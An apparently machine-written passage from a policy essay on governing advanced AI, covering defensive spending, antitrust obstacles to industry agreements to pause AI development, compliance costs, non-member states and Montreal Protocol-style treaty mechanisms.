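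Governments can begin this work without agreeing on a forecast or trusting a rival. Most of it also helps against ordinary hackers and natural epidemics, so the money is not wasted if dangerous AI arrives late. It helps less if developers lose control of a very capable system or a few companies gain too much power.

Defences could still encourage faster development, just as a levee encourages people to build on a flood plain. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in five years and then cause losses of 10 a year, or 50 over the next decade. Strong defences that cut the yearly losses to 6 would reduce the total to 30. If politicians felt safer and let the AI arrive two years sooner, the total would be 42, still below 50. It would have to arrive more than three years sooner to cancel the benefit. But if weak defences cut the yearly losses only to 9, arriving seven months sooner would be enough to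 cancel it.

Some defences also depend directly on better AI. In *Our principles*, Altman argues that as models become better at hacking, people need to use them rapidly to secure software and critical infrastructure. Using an existing model for this need not speed up development much, although the fees help to pay for the next one. But funding a stronger model to find more flaws brings forward the hacking ability that the defence is meant to counter. Masks and offline backups don't have this problem, so a planner worried about speed could buy those first.

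Rivals may also misread defences. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict defences against long-range missiles, partly because each feared that a protected opponent would be more willing to attack. A state that hardened its networks while racing to build AI could cause similar fears. Hospital backups or masks are less likely to cause them, and a government could reduce the risk further by sharing its defensive methods.

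### Competition law and the leading companies

An agreement among rivals to hold back a technology may look like a cartel. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An AI safety limit would have the opposite aim, but competitors would still be agreeing to restrict technical development.

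Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence under US antitrust law. A society of professional engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because it was up to Congress to decide whether competition was harmful. Developers would reduce the legal risk if each adopted a limit independently, but a court could still infer an agreement from their discussions.

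A law that imposed the limit would largely solve this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves. Congress could also exempt a safety agreement from competition law. The Defense Production Act already lets the government approve certain voluntary agreements for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a legal defence. Officials used that power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. It is uncertain whether that power would cover a long pause in AI training.

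A limit on capability would at first weaken the leading companies' position, though critics may also suspect that those companies want limits to protect it. Followers could keep improving until they reached the limit. If the limit stopped the leader for a year, a company three months behind would catch up and then wait with the leader for nine months. The leader therefore has the most to lose by signing, and every company has a reason to argue for a limit just above its own best model.

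However, compliance costs could favour large companies. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of annual revenue from a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% from one that earns $100 million. California reserves its strictest duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. The largest companies would also own the most chips when the limit was lifted, so they would probably pass it first. Public funding for audits would help smaller companies, but it would not remove the largest companies' advantage in chips.

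### Outsiders and slow negotiations

States outside an agreement limit what it can achieve. If only the American developers stopped, the delay would last only until a Chinese rival caught up, and the rival could catch up sooner by stealing the algorithms the Americans had stopped using. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards, but his statement does not bring China into an agreement.

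The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, suggests one way to deal with countries that don't join an agreement. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, so joining became more attractive as membership grew. States that control the supply of advanced chips could likewise sell them only to countries that accepted inspections. The comparison has limits, because chemical companies could develop substitutes and no country expected the chemicals to bring military dominance. China might also see the offer as another export control and spend more on making its own chips.

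The Montreal Protocol was quick for a treaty, but it still took more than 15 months to come into force after countries signed it. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about twentyfold in that time. A limit that seemed cautious when negotiations began could be far below what the best models can do by the time it took effect.

Negotiators can save time by agreeing on a procedure first and changing the numbers later. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. An AI agreement could give a technical committee similar power over its measures and require developers to wait at each limit unless the committee votes to let them pass. A deadlocked vote would then hold developers at the limit instead of letting them continue, as it would under the usual arrangement.

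That rule would give cautious members a veto, so governments and companies that expect large benefits from AI might refuse to sign. An agreement could instead make each stop expire after six months unless the members renewed it. More governments and companies would probably sign, but a company that disliked a stop could just wait for it to expire.
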